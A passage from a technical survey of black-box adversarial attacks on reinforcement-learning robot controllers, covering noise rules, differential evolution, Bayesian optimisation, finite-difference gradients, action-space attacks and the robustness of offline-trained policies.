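An attacker who cannot differentiate through the victim policy can still perturb its observations or actions. Heuristic attacks differ mainly in how much they evaluate a perturbation's effect before using it. The simplest apply a fixed rule without feedback. Others score candidate perturbations with a critic, and the most thorough run whole episodes and measure the return.

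### Fixed rules and random noise

Each heuristic attack by Liu and colleagues combines a channel, a magnitude and a direction. The channel is either the observation or the action. The magnitude is random, a percentage of the whole space, or a percentage of the current value. There are four possible directions, which gives up to 24 attacks. The table applies each direction to an invented action, (0.8, −0.2), with a magnitude of 25% of each torque.

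| Direction | Change | Action the robot receives |
|---|---|---|
| With the sign of each coordinate | (+0.20, −0.05) | (1.00, −0.25) |
| Against the sign of each coordinate | (−0.20, +0.05) | (0.60, −0.15) |
| One random sign for the whole vector | (+0.20, +0.05) or (−0.20, −0.05) | (1.00, −0.15) or (0.60, −0.25) |
| A random sign for each coordinate | Any of the four above | Any of the four above |

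The rule that pushes each value against its sign switches every motor off when the perturbation is 100% of the current torque, and reverses every torque at 200%. With a fixed magnitude of 0.25, the same rule changes (0.8, −0.2) to (0.55, 0.05), which weakens the strong torque and reverses the weak one. On normalised observations, the rule moves every reading towards its training average, so when the posture is unusual, the policy's input shows a more ordinary posture than the real one. Liu and colleagues found this direction the most harmful in most of their environments.

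An even simpler method, the usual baseline, adds independent random noise to every coordinate. *Constrained Black-Box Attacks Against Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that most earlier work drew this noise from a uniform or normal distribution. The paper adds a third kind, with every entry either $+\epsilon$ or $-\epsilon$.

The choice of noise distribution affects the strength of a random attack, so it partly determines how much stronger a gradient attack appears. Uniform noise between $-\epsilon$ and $\epsilon$ has a standard deviation of $0.58\,\epsilon$, compared with $\epsilon$ for random signs. On the linear policy from the previous section, random signs therefore typically shift the torque 1.7 times as far as uniform noise within the same budget. Normal noise with standard deviation $\epsilon$ exceeds the budget in about 32% of its entries unless the attacker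 clips it.

### Drawing several perturbations and keeping the worst

With a critic, an attacker can draw many noise vectors and use only the most promising one. Pattanaik and colleagues introduced this as a "naive" attack in 2017. Against a DDPG policy, it repeats these steps at every time step:

1. Draw $n$ random perturbations of the observation $s$, giving candidates $\hat s_1,\dots,\hat s_n$.
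2. Run the actor on each candidate to obtain the action $\pi(\hat s_i)$.
3. Use the critic to compute $Q(s,\pi(\hat s_i))$, the value of that action in the true state.
4. Keep the candidate with the lowest value, provided it is lower than the value of the clean action.

The attacker needs the victim's critic but only has to query the actor. The ranking also keeps the critic's state input fixed at the true state, whereas Pattanaik and colleagues' gradient attack lets that input vary when computing its direction.

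Pattanaik and colleagues compared sampling with gradient attacks on double deep Q-networks in cart-pole and mountain car, two small tasks with discrete actions. Sampling did more damage than two of the gradient attacks, the FGSM of Huang and colleagues and a multi-step gradient descent. It did less damage than Pattanaik and colleagues' own gradient attack, which also checks its candidates with $Q$. The two weaker gradient attacks used their final perturbation without checking its value. The comparison therefore supports checking candidates with a critic at least as strongly as it supports following gradients.

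Sampling works better when there are few inputs, as in cart-pole, which has four, and mountain car, which has two. On the linear policy with equal weights and two inputs, the largest upward shift among 200 uniform draws averages 91% of the sign attack's shift. This falls to 38% with HalfCheetah's 17 inputs and 15% with Ant's 111. Even 10,000 draws reach only about half of the sign attack's shift on HalfCheetah, while 200 draws of random signs reach about 64%. The best perturbation of a linear policy lies at a corner of the permitted box, and uniform draws in many dimensions almost never land near one.

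### Random search and differential evolution

A critic estimates the return, but an attacker who can run the victim in a simulator can measure it. Otomo, Kera and Kawamoto (2022), in *Adversarial joint attacks on legged robots*, multiplied the torque at joint $i$ by $1+\delta_i$ and kept the vector $\delta$ fixed for the whole episode, as a miscalibrated or partly failed motor might. Their limit, $|\delta_i|\le\epsilon$, therefore bounds the relative change in each torque. They scored each $\delta$ by its average return over $M=100$ episodes:

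$$\bar C(\delta)=\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^{M}C^{(m)}(\delta),$$

where $C^{(m)}(\delta)$ is the return of episode $m$ under the perturbation. The attacker needs neither the victim's weights nor its critic.

Random search draws $\delta$ uniformly from the permitted range, runs the 100 episodes, and keeps the vector with the lowest average so far. Earlier results do not affect later draws.

Differential evolution uses earlier results to choose new candidates. It maintains a population of $NP$ perturbations and, in each generation, tries to replace each one with a more harmful one. The steps for member $\delta^{(i)}$, called the target, are as follows.

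**Mutation.** The algorithm picks two members at random, $\delta^{(r_1)}$ and $\delta^{(r_2)}$, and adds a multiple of their difference to the best perturbation found so far:

$$v=\delta_{\text{best}}+F\,\big(\delta^{(r_1)}-\delta^{(r_2)}\big),\qquad F \text{ random between } 0.5 \text{ and } 1.$$

**Crossover.** It builds a trial vector $u$ by taking each coordinate from $v$ with probability 0.7 and from the target otherwise. One randomly chosen coordinate, $j_r$, always comes from $v$, so that the trial cannot simply copy the target:

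$$u_j=\begin{cases}v_j & \text{if } r\le 0.7 \text{ or } j=j_r,\\ \delta^{(i)}_j & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}\qquad r \text{ uniform between } 0 \text{ and } 1.$$

**Clipping.** It replaces each $u_j$ by $\max(\min(u_j,\epsilon),-\epsilon)$.

In the selection step, the attack runs the episodes with the trial $u$ and replaces the target $\delta^{(i)}$ with $u$ if $\bar C(u)\le\bar C(\delta^{(i)})$. If the trial's return is also the lowest so far, the trial becomes $\delta_{\text{best}}$.

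Here is one update for a robot with two joints and $\epsilon=0.5$. All the numbers are invented.

| Step | Joint 1 | Joint 2 | Average return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best so far, $\delta_{\text{best}}$ | −0.30 | 0.40 | 2,100 |
| Target, $\delta^{(i)}$ | 0.10 | 0.20 | 3,400 |
| Random member, $\delta^{(r_1)}$ | 0.25 | 0.35 | |
| Random member, $\delta^{(r_2)}$ | −0.15 | −0.05 | |
| Difference times $F=0.8$ | 0.32 | 0.32 | |
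| Mutant, $v$ | 0.02 | 0.72 | |
| Crossover, with $j_r=2$ and $r=0.85$ for joint 1 | 0.10 | 0.72 | |
| Clipped trial, $u$ | 0.10 | 0.50 | 2,900 |

The draw of 0.85 exceeds 0.7, so joint 1 keeps the target's value, while joint 2 must take the mutant's. The trial lowers the return from 3,400 to 2,900, so it replaces the target. The best perturbation stays the same because its return of 2,100 is still lower. The new member makes joint 1 push 10% too hard and joint 2 push 50% too hard.

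The differences between members also set the step size. Steps are large while the population is spread out and shrink as it gathers around a harmful perturbation, so the attacker doesn't have to choose a step length. Otomo and colleagues used 15 members per joint, or 120 for Ant's eight joints and 255 for the 17 joints of Humanoid, a simulated two-legged robot. Testing one generation of trials on Ant therefore takes 12,000 episodes. For the same search time on Ant, differential evolution found stronger perturbations than random search.

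In *Robustness Evaluation of Offline Reinforcement Learning for Robot Control Against Action Perturbations*, Ayabe, Otomo and colleagues (2024) applied the algorithm to policies trained only on recorded data. They chose it because many other adversaries must train alongside the policy in a live environment, which offline training does not use.

Another evolutionary method, the covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy (CMA-ES), draws candidates from a normal distribution, then shifts and reshapes the distribution towards those that scored best. *Tolerance of Reinforcement Learning Controllers against Deviations in Cyber Physical Systems* (2024) uses CMA-ES to find changes to a system that make a learned controller fail. CMA-ES had outperformed other evolutionary methods in preliminary tests. An upper search proposes 100 changes, and for each change a lower search is allowed 100 simulations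 to find a failure, for a total of 10,000 simulations.

### Bayesian optimisation

Bayesian optimisation chooses the next trial using a statistical model fitted to all earlier results, whereas differential evolution discards a perturbation once a better one replaces it. Ghosh, Berkenkamp and colleagues (2018) used Bayesian optimisation in *Verifying Controllers Against Adversarial Examples with Bayesian Optimization* to find environmental conditions that make a controller unsafe. The same procedure can search for a perturbation $w$ that lowers the return.

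The model is usually a Gaussian process. For any untried $w$, it predicts an outcome $m_n(w)$ and gives a standard deviation $\sigma_n(w)$ for its uncertainty. After $n$ trials with outcomes $y_n$,

$$m_n(w)=k_n(w)\,(K_n+\sigma^2 I)^{-1}y_n,$$
$$\sigma_n^2(w)=k(w,w)-k_n(w)\,(K_n+\sigma^2 I)^{-1}k_n(w)^{\!\top}.$$

The kernel $k(w,w')$ specifies how strongly the outcomes at two points should be related, and it normally falls as the points move apart. The vector $k_n(w)$ holds its values between $w$ and each earlier trial, the matrix $K_n$ holds its values between all pairs of earlier trials, and $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the measurement noise. Ghosh and colleagues choose the next trial by the lower confidence bound:

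$$w_{n+1}=\arg\min_w\ \big[m_n(w)-\sqrt{\beta}\,\sigma_n(w)\big].$$

The search favours points with low predictions or high uncertainty. In an invented example, one trial has given a standardised outcome of −1, $k(w,w)=1$ and the noise variance is 0.1. A nearby candidate has a kernel value of 0.8 with that trial, and a distant one has 0.1. The predicted outcome is −0.73 with uncertainty 0.65 for the near candidate, and −0.09 with uncertainty 1.00 for the distant one. With $\sqrt\beta=1$ the bounds are about −1.37 and −1.09, so the search tries the near candidate next. With $\sqrt\beta=2$ they are about −2.02 and −2.08, so it tries the distant one instead.

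CMA-ES uses the results of earlier simulations to choose where to sample next, but it compresses them into the mean and shape of its sampling distribution. Ghosh and colleagues therefore overstate the problem when they say that such methods make no use of information from earlier simulations. A full model can give the attacker evidence that no successful perturbation exists, provided that its lower confidence bound stays on the safe side everywhere and its assumptions hold. A population-based or random search that finds nothing cannot support that conclusion.

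The main assumption is that the score changes smoothly with the perturbation. Ghosh and colleagues give the example of a quadcopter that must not fly above 3 metres when its battery is below 30%. Its safety score is the larger of two smooth quantities, the battery level minus 0.3 and 3 minus the height, so the score has a kink where the two are equal. Ghosh and colleagues therefore fit a separate model to each quantity and combine the predictions afterwards. They attribute slow or failed searches in earlier work to ignoring such kinks. A legged robot's return can change even more abruptly, because a slightly larger perturbation may make the robot fall and end the episode.

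High dimensionality is the other difficulty. *Simulation-Aided Policy Tuning for Black-Box Robot Learning* (2024) describes Bayesian optimisation as typically suitable only for low-dimensional problems. In *Robustness to Adversarial Attacks in Learning-Enabled Controllers*, Xiong, Zhu and colleagues (2020) worked around this by running the search once on all features, then again on only the features that best predicted failure.

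### Estimating a gradient from evaluations

Some attacks have no access to a gradient, so they estimate it by evaluating a loss at several nearby points. This report counts them as heuristic because the attacker never differentiates through a network, but the resulting step may be nearly the same as FGSM's.

Finite differences change one coordinate at a time. If $e_i$ is the vector with a 1 in position $i$ and zeros elsewhere, and $h$ is a small number, the one-sided estimate is

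$$g_i\approx\frac{L(\hat s+h e_i)-L(\hat s)}{h}.$$

This takes $d+1$ evaluations for $d$ coordinates, because $L(\hat s)$ is computed only once. The two-sided version subtracts $L(\hat s-he_i)$ from $L(\hat s+he_i)$ and divides by $2h$, which takes $2d$ evaluations but is more accurate on a curved loss. *Adversarial Attacks on Reinforcement Learning based Energy Management Systems* (2020) uses the two-sided version against the controller of a hybrid delivery vehicle, and describes the computation as insignificant because the state has few dimensions.

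Simultaneous perturbation changes every coordinate at once. The attacker draws a vector $\Delta$ of random signs, evaluates the loss on both sides, and sets

$$g_i\approx\frac{L(\hat s+h\Delta)-L(\hat s-h\Delta)}{2h\,\Delta_i}.$$

This takes two evaluations per direction, whatever the dimension.

| Method | Evaluations for $d$ inputs | HalfCheetah, 17 inputs | Ant, 111 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-sided differences | $d+1$ | 18 | 112 |
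| Two-sided differences | $2d$ | 34 | 222 |
| Simultaneous perturbation, $m$ directions | $2m$ | $2m$ | $2m$ |

Using fewer evaluations makes the estimate less accurate. On a linear loss, the estimate for coordinate $i$ equals the true $g_i$ plus a random mixture of all the other components. If the 17 components have equal magnitude, the error's standard deviation is $\sqrt{16}=4$ times that magnitude, and only about 60% of the estimated signs are correct. Averaging over 16 directions reduces the standard deviation to the size of the true value, but it takes 32 evaluations, almost as many as two-sided differences need for the whole gradient. *BOND* (2025), a paper on training networks that contain black-box functions, also notes that averaging improves the estimate but reduces the computational advantage.

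When simultaneous perturbation uses a single direction $\Delta$ and a full sign step, it barely differs from sampling. All components of the gradient estimate share the same numerator, so the step is either $+\epsilon\Delta$ or $-\epsilon\Delta$. The attacker draws one random-sign perturbation and uses two evaluations to decide whether to flip it.

Weaknesses in the loss also affect estimated gradients. The squared change in the action has zero gradient at the clean observation, and two-sided differences on a linear policy cancel exactly there. One-sided differences give $h w_i^2$, which is never negative, so a sign step would raise every reading regardless of how each one affects the torque.

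Pan, Xiao and colleagues (2022), in *Characterizing Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning*, avoid this problem by selecting the action with the lowest $Q$ and using finite differences to move the policy's output towards it. They call this a black-box attack, but it requires $Q$ values, so an attacker who sees only torques would need another way to choose the target action. For an 84-by-84 image, two-sided differences take 14,112 queries. Pan and colleagues reduce this to between about 1,200 and 6,100 by testing random pixels, keeping those with large gradients and testing their neighbours. This depends on neighbouring inputs having similar gradients, which there is little reason to expect in a list of joint angles and velocities.

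*Learning to Attack* (2026) tests several methods on the same surrogate loss. The methods attack contextual bandits, which make a series of separate decisions with no physical state carried between them. The paper measures regret, the reward the victim loses compared with the best choices.

| How the attacker chose the perturbation | Victim's regret |
|---|---|
| Projected gradient descent | 673 |
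| Gradient estimated by an evolution strategy | 565 |
| Best of 500 random samples | 312 |
| One random perturbation, without the surrogate | 134 |

The estimated gradient produced 84% as much regret as PGD, and the best random sample produced 46%. This ordering is consistent with the linear calculation, although actions in a bandit have no later consequences that the one-step loss could miss.

### What measuring the return gains, and where it breaks down

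Whole-episode search has an advantage because its objective is the return, which includes delayed effects. If a perturbation slightly unbalances a robot and makes it fall two seconds later, the return reflects the fall, but a one-step gradient does not. Otomo and colleagues point out that the environment is neither a neural network nor a differentiable function, so an attacker cannot backpropagate from the return through the physics. Random search, differential evolution and Bayesian optimisation need only the return at the end of the episode. Sampling with a critic and finite-difference attacks on a one-step loss lack the advantage of a whole-episode objective.

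An attacker who cannot observe rewards needs another objective to guide the search. *BadWAM* (Li, Yang and Wang, 2026) uses only queries to attack robot models that predict future observations along with actions. Task rewards and success labels are unavailable during the search, so the attack maximises the change in the planned actions, the same kind of proxy that the maximal action difference (MAD) attack uses.

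Noise in measured returns affects some methods more than others. Suppose, for illustration, that returns have a standard deviation of 1,000 across episodes. An average over 100 episodes then has a standard error of 100, and the difference between two such averages has one of about 141. Differential evolution can tolerate this error because it only has to determine which of two perturbations lowers the return more. Finite differences divide the error by $h$, so with $h=0.01$ it becomes 14,100 per unit of $\delta$. If changing a joint's torque by 50% lowers the return by 1,000, the slope is only 2,000, much smaller than the error. Increasing $h$ to 0.1 reduces the error to 1,410, but the estimate then misses changes in slope within a tenth of the permitted range.

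Noise also makes the best perturbation found look more harmful than it is. The lowest of 120 averages, each with a standard error of 100, would be about 260 below the truth even if all 120 perturbations were equally harmful. Otomo and colleagues' pseudocode measures the target's return again whenever it is compared with a trial, so a member that scored low by chance can be replaced, but the lowest return on record is never revised. An attacker should therefore measure the winning perturbation again on new episodes. Otomo and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations for their final results.

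Giving every candidate the same number of episodes wastes effort on those that are easy to rank. In *Improving CMA-ES convergence speed, efficiency, and reliability in noisy robot optimization problems*, Martin and Collins (2026) give more measurement time to candidates whose order is hard to predict. In four simulated problems, their version of CMA-ES converged 24% to 65% faster than the best fixed measurement time. It was more efficient and reliable than Bayesian optimisation on complex problems, but less efficient on simple ones. They were tuning robots to perform well, but an attacker faces the same difficulty when ranking perturbations by return.

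The main limitation of these searches is that the perturbation usually stays fixed over time. Otomo and colleagues search for eight numbers on Ant. Letting the perturbation vary freely over 1,000 steps would mean searching for 8,000, far too many for a population of 120. The best adversary described earlier chooses its perturbation according to the state, so it can push a leg one way in the air and the other way on landing, which a constant vector cannot do. Whole-episode search therefore optimizes the right objective, but only over a narrow set of attacks.

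Pan and colleagues tried reusing an observation perturbation to save queries. They selected the 12 of the first 60 time steps at which $Q$ varied most between actions, averaged the estimated gradients there, and applied one perturbation to every later step. On HalfCheetah, with observations scaled between 0 and 1, the return over the first 500 steps was 8,257 without an attack. At a budget of 0.005, finite differences computed afresh at each step lowered it to 6,174, while the reused perturbation left it at 8,264. At 0.01, finite differences lowered it to 1,274 and the reused perturbation to 1,498, so a single fixed perturbation was almost as harmful as a new one at every step. The gap at the smaller budget may not be due entirely to reuse, because the reused perturbation also came from only a sample of the coordinates.

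## Attacks on the action instead of the observation

An action perturbation is applied after the policy network, so backpropagating through the actor doesn't help compute it. A single perturbation $\delta$ reduces the victim's expected return by $Q^\pi(s,a)-Q^\pi(s,a+\delta)$. A gradient-based attacker needs $\partial Q/\partial a$ to increase this reduction. An ordinary simulator doesn't provide that gradient, so the attacker must differentiate a critic or some other substitute for the reward. A search-based attacker can run the simulator and observe the reward directly. Both attackers must be able to intercept the actor's output, but neither needs its weights.

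Gradients also have less of an advantage here because actions have fewer dimensions than observations. On a linear loss, a sign attack outdoes uniform noise by a factor of $\sqrt{3d}$, which falls from 7 to 4.2 on HalfCheetah (six torques) and from 18 to 4.9 on Ant (eight torques).

An attacker with a critic may not need gradients. A well-trained policy's action usually lies near a peak of $Q$, where $Q$ curves downwards in every direction. If $Q$ curves this way throughout the box of permitted perturbations, the most harmful perturbation is at a corner. The box has 64 corners on HalfCheetah and 256 on Ant, few enough to evaluate them all at every step, but 131,072 on Humanoid, which has 17 joints.

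### The myopic attack

Lee, Ghadai and colleagues introduced two gradient-based attacks on actions in *Spatiotemporally Constrained Action Space Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*. The myopic action-space attack (MAS) chooses each perturbation as if it were the last:

$$\min_{\|\delta\|\le b}\ Q^\pi(s,\,a+\delta).$$

The attacker minimises the reward for the perturbed step plus all later rewards, assuming that the victim acts undisturbed from then on. This is the one-step objective of min-Q. The attacker takes one or more gradient steps from $a_t$ to lower the estimated reward, then projects the resulting change onto the budget $b$, which limits the size of the whole vector rather than of each coordinate.

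Lee and colleagues tried two such limits. A Euclidean limit shrinks all coordinates by the same factor. A limit on the sum of absolute changes subtracts the same amount from every magnitude and sets any that would become negative to zero. For a hypothetical change of (0.9, −0.3, 0.1) and $b=0.8$, the Euclidean projection gives about (0.75, −0.25, 0.08). The sum projection gives (0.7, −0.1, 0), which concentrates the attack on fewer motors.

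The weak point is the stand-in for the reward. For PPO victims, Lee and colleagues use the probability density of the policy itself, on the assumption that likely actions are good ones. For a Gaussian policy, its gradient is

$$\nabla_a\,\pi(a\mid s)=-\pi(a\mid s)\,\Sigma^{-1}(a-\mu).$$

Moving against this gradient pushes the action further from the mean $\mu$, in the direction that the policy's random sampling had already moved it. If the policy samples a torque slightly above the mean, MAS raises it further. The attack makes actions improbable but, like MAD, does not account for whether the deviation is harmful.

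The other victims were double deep Q-networks adapted to continuous actions, which do have a $Q$ function. For these, Lee and colleagues estimated the gradient numerically from randomly sampled actions, so this version of MAS is heuristic in this report's terminology. They cite a theorem on the convergence of gradient descent with noisy gradients, but it assumes independent errors with zero mean. They concede that this assumption is hard to verify, and the errors of a trained network are more likely to be systematic.

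### Spreading a budget over time

The look-ahead action-space attack (LAS) has a total budget $B$ for a window of $H$ steps and decides how much to spend at each. It needs a copy of the environment in the same state as the real one. At every time step, the attacker

1. runs the copy forward to the end of the window and computes a raw perturbation at each simulated step;
2. projects the list of their sizes onto $B$, which gives each step its own allowance;
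3. shrinks each perturbation to its allowance and applies only the first to the real environment;
4. subtracts the amount spent from $B$, shortens the window by one step and plans again.

When the window runs out, both $B$ and $H$ return to their original values.

LAS uses a copy of the simulator to find the time steps at which the gradient will be large, and reserves its budget for them. In the published pseudocode, the copy moves forward with the victim's clean actions, so LAS doesn't simulate the consequences of its own perturbations.

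To compare the attacks at equal budget, Lee and colleagues gave MAS $b=B/H$ at every step. They attacked PPO policies in Lunar Lander, Bipedal Walker, Hopper, HalfCheetah and Walker, and the Q-network policies in the first two. Box plots show the returns over ten episodes for each setting. On Lunar Lander with PPO and $H=5$, only LAS lowered the return at $B=3$. At $B=5$, MAS had a visible effect and LAS had a severe one. Spreading the same budget over ten steps instead of five generally did less harm.

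LAS was also generally stronger than MAS on the three MuJoCo robots. HalfCheetah was so sensitive that MAS lowered the whole distribution of returns even at $B=2$, whereas on Hopper and Walker it did not affect some episodes. The advantage of LAS shrank as budgets grew, and with a five-step window MAS eventually matched LAS.

Some of LAS's advantage may not come from looking ahead. LAS did more damage when it used a Euclidean limit over time than when it limited the sum. Suppose that all five raw perturbations in a window are equally large and exceed the budget. The sum limit then gives each step a fifth of $B$, as in MAS. The Euclidean limit gives the first step $B/\sqrt5$, or 45% of $B$, and after replanning the second step gets 28%. The attack is therefore strongest at the start of every window, even when no moment is more vulnerable than another. The comparison doesn't include an attack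 with the same bursts but no look-ahead, which would separate the two effects.

Lee and colleagues attribute the difference between the limits to recovery time. Under the sum limit, the attack applies a few strong perturbations with pauses between them, and a lander whose engine has cut out can fire it again during a pause. They also found that the measured harm depends on how the lander fails. The attacked PPO lander hovered and burned fuel until the episode ended, while the Q-network lander crashed at once, ending the episode before it could lose many more points.

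### A critic that expects further attacks

Nie, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning via Optimal Adversary Aware Policy Optimization*, correct the myopic objective by changing what the critic learns. Their critic satisfies

$$Q_{adv}(s,a)=R(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}\Big[\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\mathbb{E}_{a'\sim\pi}\,Q_{adv}(s',a'+\delta)\Big],$$

which is the recursive equation for the best adversary, carried over to actions. They prove that repeated updates converge to the value of the policy under its worst action adversary, at least when the critic can represent that value exactly. The attack then picks the $\delta$ with the lowest $Q_{adv}(s,a+\delta)$. Although it finds $\delta$ by gradient, it counts here as a learned adversary, because reinforcement learning over whole episodes determines the direction of the attack.

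Nie and colleagues tested four attacks with the same limit on the change to each torque, 0.15 on Ant and 0.2 elsewhere, with actions scaled between −1 and 1. The random-corner attack is the random-sign noise described earlier, drawn anew at each step. They trained fresh critics for every victim so that the min-Q attack didn't depend on the quality of the victim's own critic. The table gives average returns for ordinary policies.

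| Victim | Unattacked | Uniform noise | Random corner | Min-Q | Learned $Q_{adv}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, Ant | 2,964 | 2,429 | 1,876 | 540 | −114 |
| PPO, Walker2d | 4,324 | 4,283 | 3,992 | 2,511 | 1,319 |
| PPO, Hopper | 3,180 | 2,916 | 2,713 | 1,551 | 1,473 |
| TD3, Ant | 5,548 | 5,447 | 4,656 | 3,435 | 719 |
| TD3, Walker2d | 3,953 | 3,925 | 3,581 | 1,938 | 740 |
| TD3, Hopper | 3,155 | 2,145 | 2,134 | 1,110 | 621 |
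| TD3, HalfCheetah | 9,745 | 8,985 | 7,661 | 5,984 | 2,941 |

The attacks rank in the same order in every row. Random corners caused between 11% and 40% of the loss caused by the learned adversary, and min-Q between 44% and 95%. The standard errors are often several hundred points, so the last two columns for PPO on Hopper are indistinguishable. But on Ant and HalfCheetah with TD3, the one-step min-Q attack caused only about half as much loss as the learned adversary.

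Min-Q is even less reliable as a test of policies trained to resist perturbations. A TD3 policy trained on Walker2d with random action noise scored 3,830 undisturbed, 3,189 under min-Q and 1,064 under the learned adversary, so testing with min-Q alone would have made the policy look robust.

A learned adversary can also decide when to attack, as LAS does using gradients. *Keep on Going* (2025) trains an adversary that perturbs both the observations and the actions of a humanoid robot. The adversary is penalized for every step it attacks, so it learns to attack only at a few critical moments.

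### Searching for a harmful joint fault

Otomo and colleagues searched for a fault that persists through the whole episode. They multiplied the torque at each joint by a constant factor $1+\delta_i$. At $\epsilon=0.5$, a torque of 0.8 can change by up to 0.4, but a torque of 0.1 can change by only 0.05, and no torque can reverse direction. Their budgets are therefore not comparable with the additive ones in the table above.

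Otomo and colleagues attacked PPO policies for Ant and Humanoid. Besides random search and differential evolution, they tried numerical gradient descent, which starts from zero perturbation and estimates the slope by one-sided finite differences. It then divides the estimate by its largest component, takes a step and clips the result to the budget. They gave each method the same search time, 1,250 minutes on Ant and 2,250 on Humanoid.

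On Ant, differential evolution found the strongest perturbation and converged fastest. Otomo and colleagues then tested it at budgets from 0.1 to 0.5. The return fell markedly from $\epsilon=0.3$ upwards. At 0.5, the best perturbation was:

| Leg | Hip | Ankle |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.01 | +0.09 |
| 2 | +0.44 | +0.35 |
| 3 | +0.33 | +0.45 |
| 4 | +0.49 | +0.47 |

The most harmful fault thus made three legs push too hard and left the remaining leg almost normal, rather than weakening a motor. Most candidates in the final generation concentrated on leg 4, the main driving leg, where the extra torque produced too much vertical force and tended to make the robot fall.

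Part of the drop in reward on Ant may come from larger torques rather than a worse gait. Ant's reward subtracts $0.5\|a\|^2$ at each step, so larger torques lower the reward even if the robot walks normally. If all eight torques had a magnitude of 0.5 (an invented figure), this perturbation would raise the penalty from 1.0 to about 1.8 per step, an increase of roughly 800 over 1,000 steps.

### Why Humanoid resisted

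On Humanoid, differential evolution only matched random search, and no method found an effective perturbation. Returns hardly changed at any budget up to 0.5. Otomo and colleagues suggest two reasons, but tested neither. Humanoid fell many times during training, so it may have learned how not to fall. It also has fewer feet on the ground than Ant, so changes in joint torque may have less effect on its walking.

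Related work from the same laboratory helps narrow the possibilities. In *Adversarial Body Shape Search for Legged Robots*, Azakami, Kera and Kawamoto (2022) used differential evolution to change the length or thickness of body parts instead of the torques. On Humanoid, changes of 1% substantially lowered the return, and changes of 10% brought it close to zero. On Ant, changes of up to 5% in length cut the return by 60%, while changes in thickness had no significant effect.

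This counts against the idea that Humanoid had learned a general ability to stay upright, although the two experiments trained separate policies with slightly different rewards. It fits the second explanation better, since a longer leg or heavier head directly changes the robot's balance and doesn't depend on how joint torques reach the ground. It also shows that differential evolution can find harmful perturbations of a body with this many parts when they exist.

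The reward function may also contribute. Humanoid's penalty for squared torque is a fifth of Ant's, so an overpowered motor reduces its reward less unless it disrupts the walk. The result covers only constant scaling of the torques. A perturbation that changes from step to step could still topple the robot.

### Policies trained from fixed datasets

Ayabe and colleagues ran the same search against policies trained with offline reinforcement learning, which uses only recorded data. Offline methods usually keep the policy close to the recorded actions, because they cannot check their value estimates for other actions. A policy trained this way may never have learned what to do after an abnormal movement.

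The experiment compared three offline methods with PPO, SAC and TD3, which learned online by trial and error. BCQ restricts the policy to actions similar to those in the data, TD3+BC adds a penalty to TD3 for departing from the data, and IQL avoids estimating the value of actions that are not in the data. The "expert" data came from well-trained policies and the "medium" data from less-trained ones. Differential evolution ran for 30 generations against each victim. For comparison, Ayabe and colleagues also drew a random $\delta$ for each episode. Every figure below is an average over three training methods, with 1,000 episodes per method.

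| Robot and budget | Training | Unperturbed | Random $\delta$ | Differential evolution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, 0.3 | Offline, expert data | 2,533 | 1,624 | 376 |
| | Offline, medium data | 1,733 | 1,389 | 649 |
| | Online | 3,039 | 2,036 | 426 |
| HalfCheetah, 0.3 | Offline, expert data | 10,814 | 7,756 | 595 |
| | Offline, medium data | 5,536 | 5,103 | 3,281 |
| | Online | 7,187 | 5,997 | 4,180 |
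| Ant, 0.5 | Offline, expert data | 4,467 | 3,090 | −1,280 |
| | Offline, medium data | 3,980 | 3,247 | 1,711 |
| | Online | 5,641 | 4,183 | 1,427 |

Differential evolution was far more harmful than random perturbations in every row, and its effect was more consistent. For BCQ trained on Hopper's expert data, random perturbations left a return of 1,556 with a standard deviation of 1,296, so some were nearly harmless and others disastrous. Differential evolution left a return of 282 with a standard deviation of 4.

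The vulnerability of offline policies seems to come more from narrow expert data than from offline training itself. Ayabe and colleagues conclude that offline policies are more vulnerable than online ones and attribute this mainly to the offline setting, but their results vary with the training data. Offline policies trained on expert data lost 94% of their return on HalfCheetah, compared with 42% for online policies, although both groups lost about 85% on Hopper. Offline policies trained on medium data kept at least as large a share of their return as online policies on all three robots.

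Medium data cover a wider range of states and actions on HalfCheetah and Ant, and Ayabe and colleagues favour this explanation. On HalfCheetah, the medium policies also earn only about half as much without an attack, and a slower gait may be harder to upset. That alternative is less convincing on Ant, where returns differ by only 11% without an attack but by almost 3,000 under attack. The training algorithm also affects robustness. On HalfCheetah, differential evolution reduced the return by 12% for PPO, 48% for TD3 and 63% for SAC.

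Adding perturbations to the recorded actions didn't help. Random perturbations made little consistent difference, and adversarial ones lowered the return on HalfCheetah from 10,814 to 857 even without disturbances. The altered datasets paired the perturbed actions with the original outcomes, so the policies learned from actions that had never produced those outcomes.

Further training in the simulator did help. *Adversarial Fine-tuning in Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning for Robust Robot Control* (Ayabe, Kera and Kawamoto, 2025) took offline policies trained on expert data and trained them for another million steps in the simulator. The table gives their scores under newly generated differential-evolution perturbations, with 0 for a random policy and 100 for an expert.

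| Robot | Offline only | Practice without perturbations | Practice with random perturbations | Practice with adversarial perturbations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 13.7 | 16.7 | 57.4 | 83.5 |
| HalfCheetah | 12.1 | 41.0 | 51.7 | 55.3 |
| Ant | −21.0 | 32.9 | 56.2 | 91.6 |

Fine-tuning without any perturbations produced two thirds of the improvement on HalfCheetah, about half on Ant and almost none on Hopper. The HalfCheetah and Ant results support the view that those policies had lacked varied experience. The main description of the experiment does not specify which policy the new search attacked, so it is unclear how much robustness the last column demonstrates. Perturbations found against the original offline policy would test whether fine-tuning had repaired its old weaknesses, whereas a search against the fine-tuned policy could find new ones.

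## How much return each kind of attack destroys

Comparing noise, rule-based and gradient-based attacks with each other shows which does the most harm, but not how much harm is possible. One attack can halve a policy's return while another with the same budget makes the robot run backwards. Learned adversaries are a useful reference for the possible harm because they minimise the return of the whole episode instead of a one-step objective.

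### How a learned adversary plans ahead

Zhang and colleagues (2021) introduced the standard learned adversary, which later papers call SA-RL. The victim is part of the adversary's environment, and the adversary's reward is the negative of the victim's. An ordinary algorithm such as PPO updates the adversary's network after each batch of steps.

When the adversary chooses $\hat s$ in state $s$, the next state is $s'$ with probability

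$$\hat p(s'\mid s,\hat s)=\sum_a \pi(a\mid\hat s)\,p(s'\mid s,a),$$

where an integral replaces the sum if actions are continuous. The victim's policy $\pi$ affects both this probability and the adversary's expected reward. The adversary doesn't need to compute either, because it learns from the states and rewards that the simulator returns.

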